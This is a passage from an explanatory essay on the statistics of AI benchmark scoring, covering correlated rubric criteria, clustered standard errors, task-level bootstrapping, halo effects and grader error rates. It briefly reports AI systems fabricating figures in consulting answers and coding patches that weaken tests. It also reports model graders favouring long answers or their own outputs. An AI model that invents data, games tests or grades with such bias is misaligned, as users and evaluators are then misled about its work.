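Starace and colleagues don't report ρ, but they publish the score of every run, so it can be estimated roughly. The best system in their main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 20%. A single yes-or-no grade with a 20% success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points, and the score of one run on one paper had a standard deviation of about 10.4. Averaging *k* independent grades divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so each run was about as informative as (40/10.4)², or 15, independent grades. The total for the 20 papers is just under 300 independent grades, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.066. This estimate ignores the weights in the rubrics, and another system could have a different ρ.

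Fifteen is far below 416 but far above one, so Starace and colleagues have a point here. If each paper had produced only a pass or a fail, with the same 20% average, the standard error for one pass through the benchmark would have been 8.9 points. With partial credit it was about 2.3. Detailed grading therefore makes up for some of the missing papers, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the number of papers and on ρ, and a longer rubric changes neither.

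Other benchmarks have much higher correlations. On the consulting benchmark, experts scored 210 answers from 0 to 3 on five broad qualities. Asthana and colleagues found that the correlations between these qualities ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. At that level, five scores are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The scores are one reader's general impressions of one document, so they probably overlap more than narrow factual checks do.

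*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, is an even more extreme case. It generates about 45 questions from each rule, and models tend to get nearly all the questions about a rule right or nearly all wrong. The intraclass correlation averages 0.896 over 30 models, so the design effect is about 40 and several thousand questions provide only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, a difference smaller than the uncorrected margin and far too small to rank them under the corrected one.

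### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't need to know ρ to get the right standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a method from the social sciences to language model tests that measures the correlation directly from the scores. Let *N* be the total number of grades, *xᵢ* one of them, and *x̄* the average of them all. The *clustered standard error* is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups } g}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in } g} (x_i - \bar{x})\Big)^2}$$

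The inner sum adds up the differences between the grades in one group and the average, and the outer sum adds up the squares of these totals. If most grades in a group lie on the same side of the average, their differences accumulate and the standard error grows. If grades within a group are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Suppose a system attempts four tasks with five criteria each and meets 5, 4, 1 and 0 of them, for a total of 10 out of 20, or 50%. Each grade is 1 or 0, so it lies half a point above or below the average of 0.5. Treating the 20 grades as independent gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The clustered formula first adds up the differences from the average within each task, which gives 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares of these sums add up to 17. Dividing by 20² and taking the square root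 gives a standard error of about 21 points, almost twice as large.

The four task scores are 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%. Their standard deviation divided by √4 is also 21 points if we divide the sum of squared distances from the mean by 4. (Dividing by 3, as is usual for a small sample, gives 24, which suggests that the clustered formula underestimates the standard error with so few tasks.) When each task has the same weight, clustering by task amounts to reducing each task to one score and using the simple formula with *n* equal to the number of tasks.

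Miller measured the effect on three existing tests with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains each school mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from squaring his ratios and treating the groups as equal in size:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective questions | Implied ρ |
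|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

The DROP questions give only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions would, though that is still more than one question from each of the 588 passages would give. RACE-H loses little information because it has only three or four questions per passage and they are weakly related. None of these tests has groups of questions nearly as large as the set of criteria in a PaperBench rubric.

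### These tasks or tasks like them

All of this treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population, which Miller calls a "super-population" of questions. An evaluator could also ask only how well the system does on these exact tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call these "different goals" and show how the uncertainty differs between the two.

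Each task has a true score for a given system, which is the average the system would reach over endless runs. Let τ² be the variance of these true scores from task to task, and ω² the average variance between runs of the same task. An average of *r* runs lies around the task's true score with variance ω²/*r*. Averaging over *n* tasks divides both variances by *n*:

$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\omega^2}{nr}$$

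Both terms count if we want to estimate performance on similar tasks. If we only care about these exact tasks, τ²/*n* drops out because the tasks are fixed, and only the variation between runs remains, including any inconsistency in the grading. More runs can make that variation as small as we like, but they leave τ²/*n* unchanged. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same lower limit for robots, where repeating one set-up, however often, doesn't show how the robot would do in a new one.

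*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the difference with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each model always gives the same answers when rerun, so the second is certainly better on these questions. But the number of correct answers in a fresh set of 100 questions would typically vary by about five, so a gap of two is almost no evidence of which model is better in general.

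Sometimes only the exact tasks matter, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and a particular open problem that someone wants solved. The same is true for a company that wants to automate 20 specific monthly reports. For most benchmarks, though, the tasks stand for something larger. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure how autonomously AI systems can work, as part of the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which don't depend on whether a system can replicate the benchmark's 20 papers in particular.

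The larger population is hard to define. PaperBench excludes papers that need several machines, closed models or new data from human participants, and its team contacted 42 authors before 20 agreed to help. At best, the benchmark therefore represents papers that would pass the same filters and whose authors would cooperate. Extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, and no standard error accounts for it.

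Published error bars follow both conventions, often under the same name. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, calculates its standard errors from repeated runs of fixed tasks. One system averaged 0.5053, with a standard error of 0.0058, which describes how much the average would vary if the same system attempted the same tasks again. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, also reports a spread between runs, which was below 0.5 points on every task type it measured. The paper warns against using this spread to compare models because the spread omits the main source of uncertainty, the choice of items.

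*CTBench* (2026), by contrast, runs each of 234 telecom troubleshooting tasks once and calculates most of its standard errors across tasks. These standard errors cover variation both across tasks and between runs, although the paper describes them as capturing only the first. When each task has one run, the scatter of the scores already contains both τ² and ω², but the standard error can't separate them. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) separates them for some of its systems by giving an interval for the choice of tasks and a standard deviation for repeated runs.

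### The error bars on PaperBench

PaperBench's main result, published in April 2025, was a score of 21.0 ± 0.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that much stronger systems have since replaced. The result is still useful here because Starace and colleagues published the score for each of the model's three runs on each of the 20 papers.

The main results describe the ± figure as one standard error of the mean but don't specify what was averaged. An appendix table that splits the scores by type of requirement is clearer, since its standard errors are "computed across three seeds", meaning three runs. The headline figure is consistent with the same method. Averaging the 20 papers separately for each run gives 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%. The standard deviation of these three numbers divided by √3 is 0.8 points if we divide the sum of squared deviations by 3, and 1.0 if we divide by 2, as is usual.

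Two published numbers don't match the detailed results. Claude's 60 scores average 19.8%, not the reported 21.0%, and that gap is larger than the published error bar. The reported average for o1, 13.2%, is right, but the paper gives its error bar as 0.3, while the method that yields 0.8 for Claude also yields 0.8 for o1. Both error bars are very rough because each is calculated from only three numbers.

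The ±0.8 measures how much the score would vary if Claude attempted the same 20 papers again. To see how the score might change with 20 other papers, we need the spread across papers. Claude's average score on a paper ranged from 5% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 2.0 points, about two and a half times the published 0.8. Two standard errors either side of 19.8% gives a range of about 16% to 24%.

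| What counts as one observation | Number | Standard error of Claude's score |
|---|---|---|
| One grade on one criterion | 24,948 | 0.25 points |
| One pass through the same 20 papers | 3 | 0.8 points |
| One run on one paper | 60 | 1.3 points |
| One paper | 20 | 2.0 points |

Only the last row gives the right standard error for a claim about papers in general. The first row counts each of the thousands of requirements as a separate observation, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of eight. GPT-5.5's standard error of 3.7 points is also calculated across papers, and it is larger because its scores varied more from paper to paper.

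Starace and colleagues noticed how much scores on a single paper varied and advise using several runs. In their data, the standard deviation of Claude's scores between runs on the same paper (ω) was about 6.6 points, and the standard deviation of its true scores across papers (τ) was about 8.0. One run per paper would give a standard error of 2.3 points. Three runs would reduce it to 2.0, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.8.

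### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Runs of the same task are correlated for the same reason as criteria are: a paper that is hard to replicate in one run is still hard in the next. The design effect therefore applies to runs too, with *m* as the number of runs per task. Claude's runs on the same paper had an intraclass correlation of about 0.6, so its 60 runs were equivalent to about 27 independent ones. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office assistants in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. At that correlation, five runs of one task provide as much information as about 1.7 runs on separate tasks.

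The same arithmetic limits repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same item ten times. For the model whose judgments were least correlated, the ten judgments were equivalent to 1.81 independent ones. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and no number of judgments could be equivalent to more than 1.99.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task before calculating anything else. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three runs per task and states, "The unit of inference is the task, not the seed." Miller gives the same advice and warns against pooling all the answers in one calculation, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

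For more complicated scores, evaluators often use the *bootstrap*, a method that imitates drawing new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. The important choice is what to draw. ClawsBench draws whole tasks:

1. Average the runs of each task, so that every task has one score.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
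3. Average the scores of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If four tasks score 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%, drawing four scores with replacement might give 80, 80, 0 and 100, which average 65%, or 20, 0, 0 and 80, which average 25%. The spread of these averages reflects how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. For a plain average, we can calculate the spread without drawing samples. For Claude on PaperBench, it is 1.9 points, almost the same as the standard error across papers.

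Resampling single runs or grades rather than whole tasks treats results from the same task as independent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only the runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty of tests in which AI systems operate a computer. It proposes resampling scenarios first, then runs within each sampled scenario.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026) keeps detailed grades without treating each one as an independent observation. Its tasks are long data analyses in which each turn is graded separately, and the paper reports accuracy by type of turn. Because a task can contain several turns of the same type, the bootstrap draws whole tasks and recalculates the accuracy over all their turns. The same procedure would give an interval for a group of rubric criteria, such as all those about execution. *Autorubric* (2026) instead draws single decisions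 when it estimates how accurately a language model grades students' chemistry answers. It calls the resulting intervals merely descriptive, because the 819 decisions include many about the same student's answer.

The task is not always the right unit either. If tasks come in related groups, an evaluator should sample whole groups rather than individual tasks. FinEvo-Bench, for example, has 120 tasks but only 20 rubrics, each shared by six tasks. If tasks that share a rubric resemble each other, the benchmark's effective number of tasks is between 20 and 120.

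## How much information each further criterion adds

A longer rubric does little for precision when the grades on one answer mostly agree. On the consulting benchmark of Asthana and colleagues, where the average correlation was about 0.60, five expert scores are worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The design effect also shows what each further criterion would add:

| Criteria per answer | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
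|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| unlimited | 10 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6 between criteria, the second criterion adds a quarter of an independent observation, and the next 18 together add a little over a third of one.

Correlated criteria are still useful for judging one answer, rather than a system's average over many tasks, because criteria that agree confirm each other. The standard measure is reliability, the correlation expected between the average of these *m* criteria and the average of *m* others of the same kind. It equals *m*ρ/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), which at ρ = 0.6 rises from 0.60 for one criterion to 0.88 for five. Uncorrelated criteria would have nothing in common, and it would be hard to say what their average meant.

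### How many things the five scores measure

The correlations on the consulting benchmark vary from pair to pair:

| | Analysis | Relevance | Execution | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data accuracy | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Analysis | | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | | | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Execution | | | | 0.54 |

Data accuracy and format are the most weakly correlated pair, presumably because a report can present invented figures neatly. Asthana and colleagues infer that the five scores reflect two or three underlying factors, meaning unobserved qualities that each affect several scores. They did not run a factor analysis, and the published correlations suggest fewer factors. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 68% of the total, and the second for only 13%. A common rule of thumb is to keep only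 components that capture more than one score's share of the variation, here 20%, which leaves one. The second component contrasts data accuracy and execution with relevance and format. That contrast makes sense, so I read the table as showing one strong factor and perhaps a weak second.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 30 ratings that people gave to language models. The analysis found four factors, although the designers had planned for five dimensions. The estimated correlation between two of those dimensions, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

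The consulting correlations pool 210 answers from 70 tasks and three AI systems. A hard task or a weak system lowers all five scores, so some of the 0.60 correlation reflects differences between tasks and systems. Differences between systems seem to matter little, because the correlation between an answer's expert average and its share of checks passed is 0.80 over all answers and 0.75 to 0.77 within each system. Asthana and colleagues don't report correlations within a task, and three answers per task would be too few to estimate them.

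### Why grades on one answer move together

Scores on different criteria are correlated, most obviously because good work tends to be good in several respects. A single failure can also lower several scores at once. A language model sorted the experts' comments on the consulting answers by type of failure, and it classified 27 of Claude's 70 answers as written without reading the input files. Such an answer will get the data, the analysis and the calculations wrong. This correlation comes from the work itself, so no change to the grading should remove it.

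Criteria can also depend on each other directly, as PaperBench's criteria about execution and results all depend on one script. This correlation is real too, but other kinds of dependence don't show up in the grades. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that credit for using evidence means little if the facts are wrong, and that leaving out a warning about medical uncertainty is mainly a fault in an answer that gives medical advice. A grader can judge each of these criteria correctly and still produce a total that includes undeserved credit or penalties.

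Lv and colleagues discount a criterion when its prerequisite probably fails. If a strong prerequisite fails, the criterion keeps 20% of its value. For example, if the grader gives an answer a 90% chance of meeting a criterion and a 50% chance of meeting its strong prerequisite, the criterion counts as 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. Two small models trained with such scores did 5.5 to 8.4 points better on three benchmarks than the same models trained with plain sums. Removing all credit after a failed prerequisite did worse than plain sums, and Lv and colleagues consider such strict rules brittle when the grader makes mistakes. The discount makes scores on the criteria more correlated, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that a rubric is good.

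Overlapping wording is a flaw in the rubric. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. An evaluator can look for such overlap before grading by comparing the wording of the criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted eight kinds of flaws in 60 expert-written rubrics. Their measure of near-identical wording responded only to the planted duplicates.

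*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) keeps similar criteria instead of merging them. It has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and deletes only exact duplicates, arguing that a point several roles raise independently is probably important. That is a good reason to give the point more weight, but three versions of the same check still don't count as three separate observations.

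### The grader's overall impression

The remaining cause of correlation is the grader. Someone who likes a report as a whole may grade each part of it more kindly. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, which Thorndike documented in 1920. A correlation due to halo is an artefact, because it would disappear if the grader judged each criterion on its merits. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its model graders judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, and *Autorubric* is designed around the same practice.

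High correlations between criteria don't prove halo on their own, because good writers really are good at several things. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, and their scores on different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. After Sunkavalli controlled for essay quality, grader strictness and competency difficulty, an average correlation of 0.26 remained.

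To test whether the grading had caused the leftover correlation, Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models to score each competency in a separate request. The median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so the difference must come from how the models graded them. The absolute size of these correlations is much less trustworthy. For one set of English essays, the same human graders had leftover correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 in another that included the models' scores. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that models show at least as much halo as trained people, but a second suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

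*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a more general check. Keep the answer and the criterion the same, and change only the other criteria in the request:

- grade the criterion alone, then with the whole rubric;
- grade it with a few others, then with more;
- change the order;
- add criteria that belong to a different conversation.

The verdict on a criterion should not depend on whether it is graded separately or jointly with others. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, graded medical conversations both ways, the verdicts agreed on 89% of criteria, but the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, since repeating the same grading gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. A verdict that depends on the other criteria graded with it is not an independent observation, although the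 test doesn't show that verdicts shift in the same direction, as they would under a halo effect.

Changing the grader can change the correlations between criteria too. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), several qualities of feedback to students correlated positively when people graded 200 examples, but most pairs had correlations near zero when a language model graded 2,000. The people may have let their overall impression of the feedback influence their scores for individual qualities, or the model's scores may have been too noisy to show real correlations.

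On the consulting benchmark, one expert scored all five qualities of an answer and the second only reviewed the grades, so part of the 0.60 could come from a halo effect, where one person's impression of an answer affects several of its scores. Having a different expert score each quality of the same answers would show whether it does.

### What remains once quality is known

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for ability tests, offers a way to separate the shared cause from the rest. It gives each answer a quality *z*. Each criterion has a difficulty *b*, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination *a*, which determines how steeply that chance rises with quality. In one common version, the probability that an answer meets the criterion is

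$$P = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the cumulative normal distribution. The theory usually assumes *local independence*: among answers of the same quality, whether an answer meets one criterion tells us nothing about whether it meets another.

Suppose half the answers are good and meet each of two criteria with probability 90%, while the other half are poor and meet each with probability 30%. Within each half, the two criteria are uncorrelated. Overall, 60% of answers meet each criterion. If the criteria were also uncorrelated across all answers, 36% would meet both, but 45% do, which gives a correlation of 0.375.

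Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tested this assumption on four collections of prompts with rubrics. They took 48 answers to each prompt, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every criterion, and measured how much the verdict on one criterion reveals about another. The fitted quality of the answers explained 72.8% to 85.3% of this dependence. Much of the clearest leftover dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% were more closely related than the model allows, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data that satisfy local independence. The least similar pairs were almost the same as in the simulations.

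Shared quality is the main cause in these data, and overlapping criteria contribute to a lesser extent. However, "fitted quality" is whatever the verdicts have in common, so it would also include any halo effect from the grader. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade each criterion in a separate request, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

There was also little dependence to explain, as the average correlation was only 0.04 to 0.12. It may be lower than the consulting benchmark's 0.60 for several reasons. All the answers here respond to the same prompt, so differences in task difficulty don't affect it. The criteria are also specific yes-or-no requirements rather than broad qualities, and the grader considers them one at a time. A correlation measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to the correlation in another. The consulting figure is more relevant to a system's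 average over many tasks, while the lower figures apply when comparing several answers to one task.

When criteria correlate this weakly, each one adds new information, but a short rubric ranks answers unreliably. Yazdani and colleagues split each rubric into random halves and ranked the same answers with both. When they scored answers by adding up points, the rank correlation was 0.12 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is about what one would expect. If each half had five criteria that correlated at 0.1 with one another and with those in the other half, the two half-scores would correlate at about 0.36, which corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.23.

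Many criteria also fail to distinguish between the answers being graded. In groups of eight answers to the same prompt, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all eight. In the model, a criterion that an answer has a 50% chance of meeting gives almost three times as much information about the answer's quality as an equally discriminating criterion with a 95% chance, and nearly nine times as much as one with a 99% chance. A criterion that every current system meets doesn't help rank those systems, but it may be worth keeping because a future system could fail it.

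### A different rubric for the same task

Two experts who write rubrics for the same task will not choose the same criteria. In this sense a rubric is a sample, just as the tasks are. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, make this idea explicit for patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. They want to know the weighted share of all the task's requirements that a patch meets. An AI agent explores the code and writes about ten criteria, rather than a full list of requirements, and a second model grades the patch on them. Either the choice of criteria or the grading can make the score wrong.

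To compare the variation between repeated gradings with the variation between rubrics, Gerek and colleagues had the agent write three separate rubrics for each of 100 tasks and graded four patches per task five times with each rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch's scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.0200 between repeated gradings with one rubric and 0.0814 between rubrics, about four times as large. With a fixed rubric, all five gradings put the four patches in the same order on 63 of the 100 tasks. Any two of the rubrics produced the same order on only 33 to 37 tasks.

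Repeated grading with one rubric therefore misses most of this uncertainty, much as repeated runs on the same tasks miss the variation between tasks. Some of it averages out across tasks. If each of 20 tasks has its own rubric and the errors are unrelated, a standard deviation of 8 points per task adds only about 1.8 points to the standard error of the average. The three sets of rubrics were also about equally good at distinguishing working patches from broken ones. A patch that passed the software tests had an 84%, 84% and 82% chance, respectively, of outscoring one that failed them on the same task. But averaging won't help if the agent never writes a certain kind of criterion, because that gap will affect every task.

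Longer rubrics made almost no difference in a small comparison by the same team, which used tasks from a single software project. Rubrics with about 23 criteria ranked a passing patch above a failing one 75.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% for rubrics with about 10. Only 32 tasks had both passing and failing patches. The code changes were also small, so a large project might well need more criteria.

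*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of rubrics written by language models, found even less stable results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several rubrics for each of 45 test cases, and in 27 cases the verdict depended on which rubric was used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96% and 98% with one rubric per case, but both averaged about 82% with three, and the gap between them was too small to be meaningful.

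Both experiments used rubrics written by models, and rubrics written by experts might agree with each other more or less than these did. PaperBench has only one rubric per paper, so it can't be used to measure this. An evaluator could measure it by commissioning a second, independent rubric for a few tasks and grading the same answers with both.

### Using criteria to find weaknesses

A criterion that adds almost nothing to precision can still show what went wrong. On the consulting benchmark, data accuracy and execution have the highest correlation of any pair, but a developer needs to know whether a system invents figures or miscalculates with correct ones. The number of answers that received a zero on each quality gives some idea:

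| Quality | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data accuracy | 7 | 22 | 16 |
| Analysis | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Relevance | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Execution | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Format | 7 | 11 | 16 |

Claude's zeros are concentrated in data accuracy. Consistent with this, the experts mentioned fabricated data in their comments on 48 of Claude's 70 answers, compared with 17 for o3 and 16 for Gemini.

Some criteria are useful for diagnosis even though they hardly predict success. Gerek and colleagues sort their criteria into four groups. Three of the groups each rank a passing patch above a failing one about 77% of the time. The fourth, which covers misconduct such as weakening the tests, does so only 58% of the time, because a patch can be free of misconduct and still not fix the problem. Shortening the rubric to only the best predictors would therefore remove the criteria that catch cheating.

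Looking for weaknesses involves many comparisons, which makes false findings likely. Suppose two systems are equally good on all of 20 criteria, and an evaluator tests each criterion at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the 416 criteria of an average PaperBench rubric, the evaluator should expect about 21 false findings. Correlation between the criteria does not change that expected number, but it makes false findings appear in clusters. Five related criteria that all seem to favour one system look like a convincing pattern, even if a single lucky run produced all five results.

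The zeros in the table allow 15 comparisons, one for each quality and pair of systems. By a simple test of proportions, which ignores that the systems attempted the same tasks, six of the 15 gaps have a p-value below 0.05. The *Bonferroni correction* divides this threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0033. Only the gap between Claude's 22 zeros and o3's 7 on data accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.002, is below the new threshold. The four gaps of 16 to 7, with p-values of about 0.04, are not. Some of those four are probably real, since chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 15 comparisons on average, but these data can't show which.

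A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of comparisons. Every result up to the last one below its limit counts as a finding. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.40, Bonferroni would accept only the first, while this method accepts the first four. Aich and colleagues used it for the 136 comparisons between their eight planted flaws and 17 measures. About seven comparisons would have looked significant without a correction even if none of the measures worked, and 46 were significant after the correction.

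On the consulting zeros, the less strict method also leaves only the gap in data accuracy statistically significant. Making fewer comparisons helps more than switching to that method. Under Bonferroni, an evaluator who decides in advance to compare two systems on four groups of criteria needs a p-value below 0.0125, while testing 416 criteria separately requires one below about 0.0001.

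## Errors made by graders, and which of them average out

All these tests assume the grades are right, but on long tasks the grader is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. Some of these mistakes average out over many grades, but others remain no matter how many criteria, tasks or runs an evaluation has.

Suppose a model grades 20 tasks with 50 criteria each and makes four kinds of error. It misjudges 10% of the criteria at random, with as many wrong passes as wrong fails. It misunderstands something about each task, which moves the task's score up or down by about 5 points. It is too generous about one kind of criterion, such as "supports its claims with sources". Such criteria make up a tenth of every rubric, and their pass rate is 30 points too high. Finally, it is a little too generous about everything, which adds 5 points. The table shows how many points each error typically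 adds to or takes from the benchmark's average:

| Error | 20 tasks, 50 criteria each | 20 tasks, 500 criteria each | 200 tasks, 50 criteria each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in single grades | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Common to all grades on one task | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Common to one kind of criterion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Common to all grades | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Longer rubrics reduce only the random errors, while more tasks also reduce the errors specific to single tasks. Neither removes the leniency in the last two rows, which remains until someone notices it and changes the grader or the rubric. Grading the same answers again doesn't remove it either, because that only averages out verdicts that vary between gradings. Leniency doesn't distort a comparison of two systems if it raises both scores equally, but it often raises one more than the other.

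### How errors distort a pass rate

Random errors cancel out completely only if wrong passes are as common as wrong fails. If a system meets 20% of the criteria, the grader has four times as many opportunities for a wrong pass as for a wrong fail. A grader that misjudges a random 10% of the criteria would then report an average pass rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this bias with two error rates. *Sensitivity*, written *q*₁, is the probability that the grader passes a criterion that the answer meets. *Specificity*, written *q*₀, is the probability that it fails a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Let θ be the true share of criteria met. Correct passes make up θ*q*₁ of all grades, and wrong passes make up (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀). The observed pass rate is their sum:

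$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta$$

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, a system that truly meets 60% of the criteria scores 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 59%, and one that meets 40% scores 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 46%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13 because the formula multiplies every difference by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, which is 0.65 here. This compresses the scale to a range from 20%, for a system that meets no criteria, to 85%, for one that meets them all.

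A gap that shrinks stays almost as easy to detect if each task's score is an average over many criteria, because the differences between tasks shrink by the same factor. If each task yields a single pass or fail, those differences hardly change, so detecting a gap of 13 points takes about (20/13)², or 2.4, times as many tasks as detecting one of 20.

The distortion is worse when the error rates differ between systems. Suppose two systems both meet half the criteria, but one writes long, confident reports in which the grader overlooks more failures, so its specificity for that system falls from 0.80 to 0.70. That system scores 57.5% and the other 52.5%, a 5-point gap even though they performed equally well. Such differences in error rates are plausible. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which model graders favoured longer answers regardless of quality,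 or answers that the same model had written. On the spatial biology tasks of Diks and colleagues, rubric scores differed between models by more than differences in their success could explain.

The choice of grader can therefore change the result of a comparison. *Autorubric* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same reports, written by systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 65 research questions. Both graders ranked the systems in that order, but OpenAI's lead over xAI was 4 points with Claude as the grader and 15 with Gemini. Google's lead over OpenAI was 7 points and statistically significant with Claude (p = 0.003), but 4 points and not significant with Gemini (p = 0.22). Nobody graded the reports by hand for this comparison, so we can't tell from it which grader was more accurate.

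All-or-nothing scoring magnifies grading errors. If the grader's errors are independent and its sensitivity is 0.85, an answer that meets all 15 of its criteria has a 0.85¹⁵, or 9%, chance of passing. With four criteria, the chance would be 52%. A low pass rate under this rule can be due to the grader as much as to the system.

### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

People call a grader "reliable" for three reasons. *Repeatability* is how often it gives the same verdict when it regrades an answer. *Agreement* is how often two graders give the same verdict on an answer. *Accuracy* is how often a verdict matches the *reference grade*, an expert's judgment that the evaluator treats as correct. High repeatability or agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a grader can repeat its own mistakes and two graders can make the same ones.

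A percentage of matching verdicts can also look impressive when the grader has learned nothing about the answers. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, a grader that always says "met" will nearly always be right. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of matching verdicts, and *pₑ* is the share expected to match if each grader kept its overall pass rate but assigned its passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

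The chemistry data in *Autorubric* show how much this matters. Gemini 3 Flash graded students' exam answers on 27 criteria, and the paper compares its verdicts with those of human graders. On several criteria it matched them on 27 of 29 answers, or 93.1%, but kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.85. The following counts reproduce three of the published values:

| Answers one grader passes | Answers the other passes | Matching verdicts | Expected by chance | κ |
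|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 0.00 |
| 28 | 26 | 93.1% | 86.9% | 0.47 |
| 19 | 19 | 93.1% | 54.8% | 0.85 |

In the last row, the chance that both graders pass an answer is (19/29)², and the chance that both fail it is (10/29)². These add up to 0.548, so κ = (0.931 − 0.548)/(1 − 0.548) = 0.85. In the first row, one grader passes everything, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers fail.

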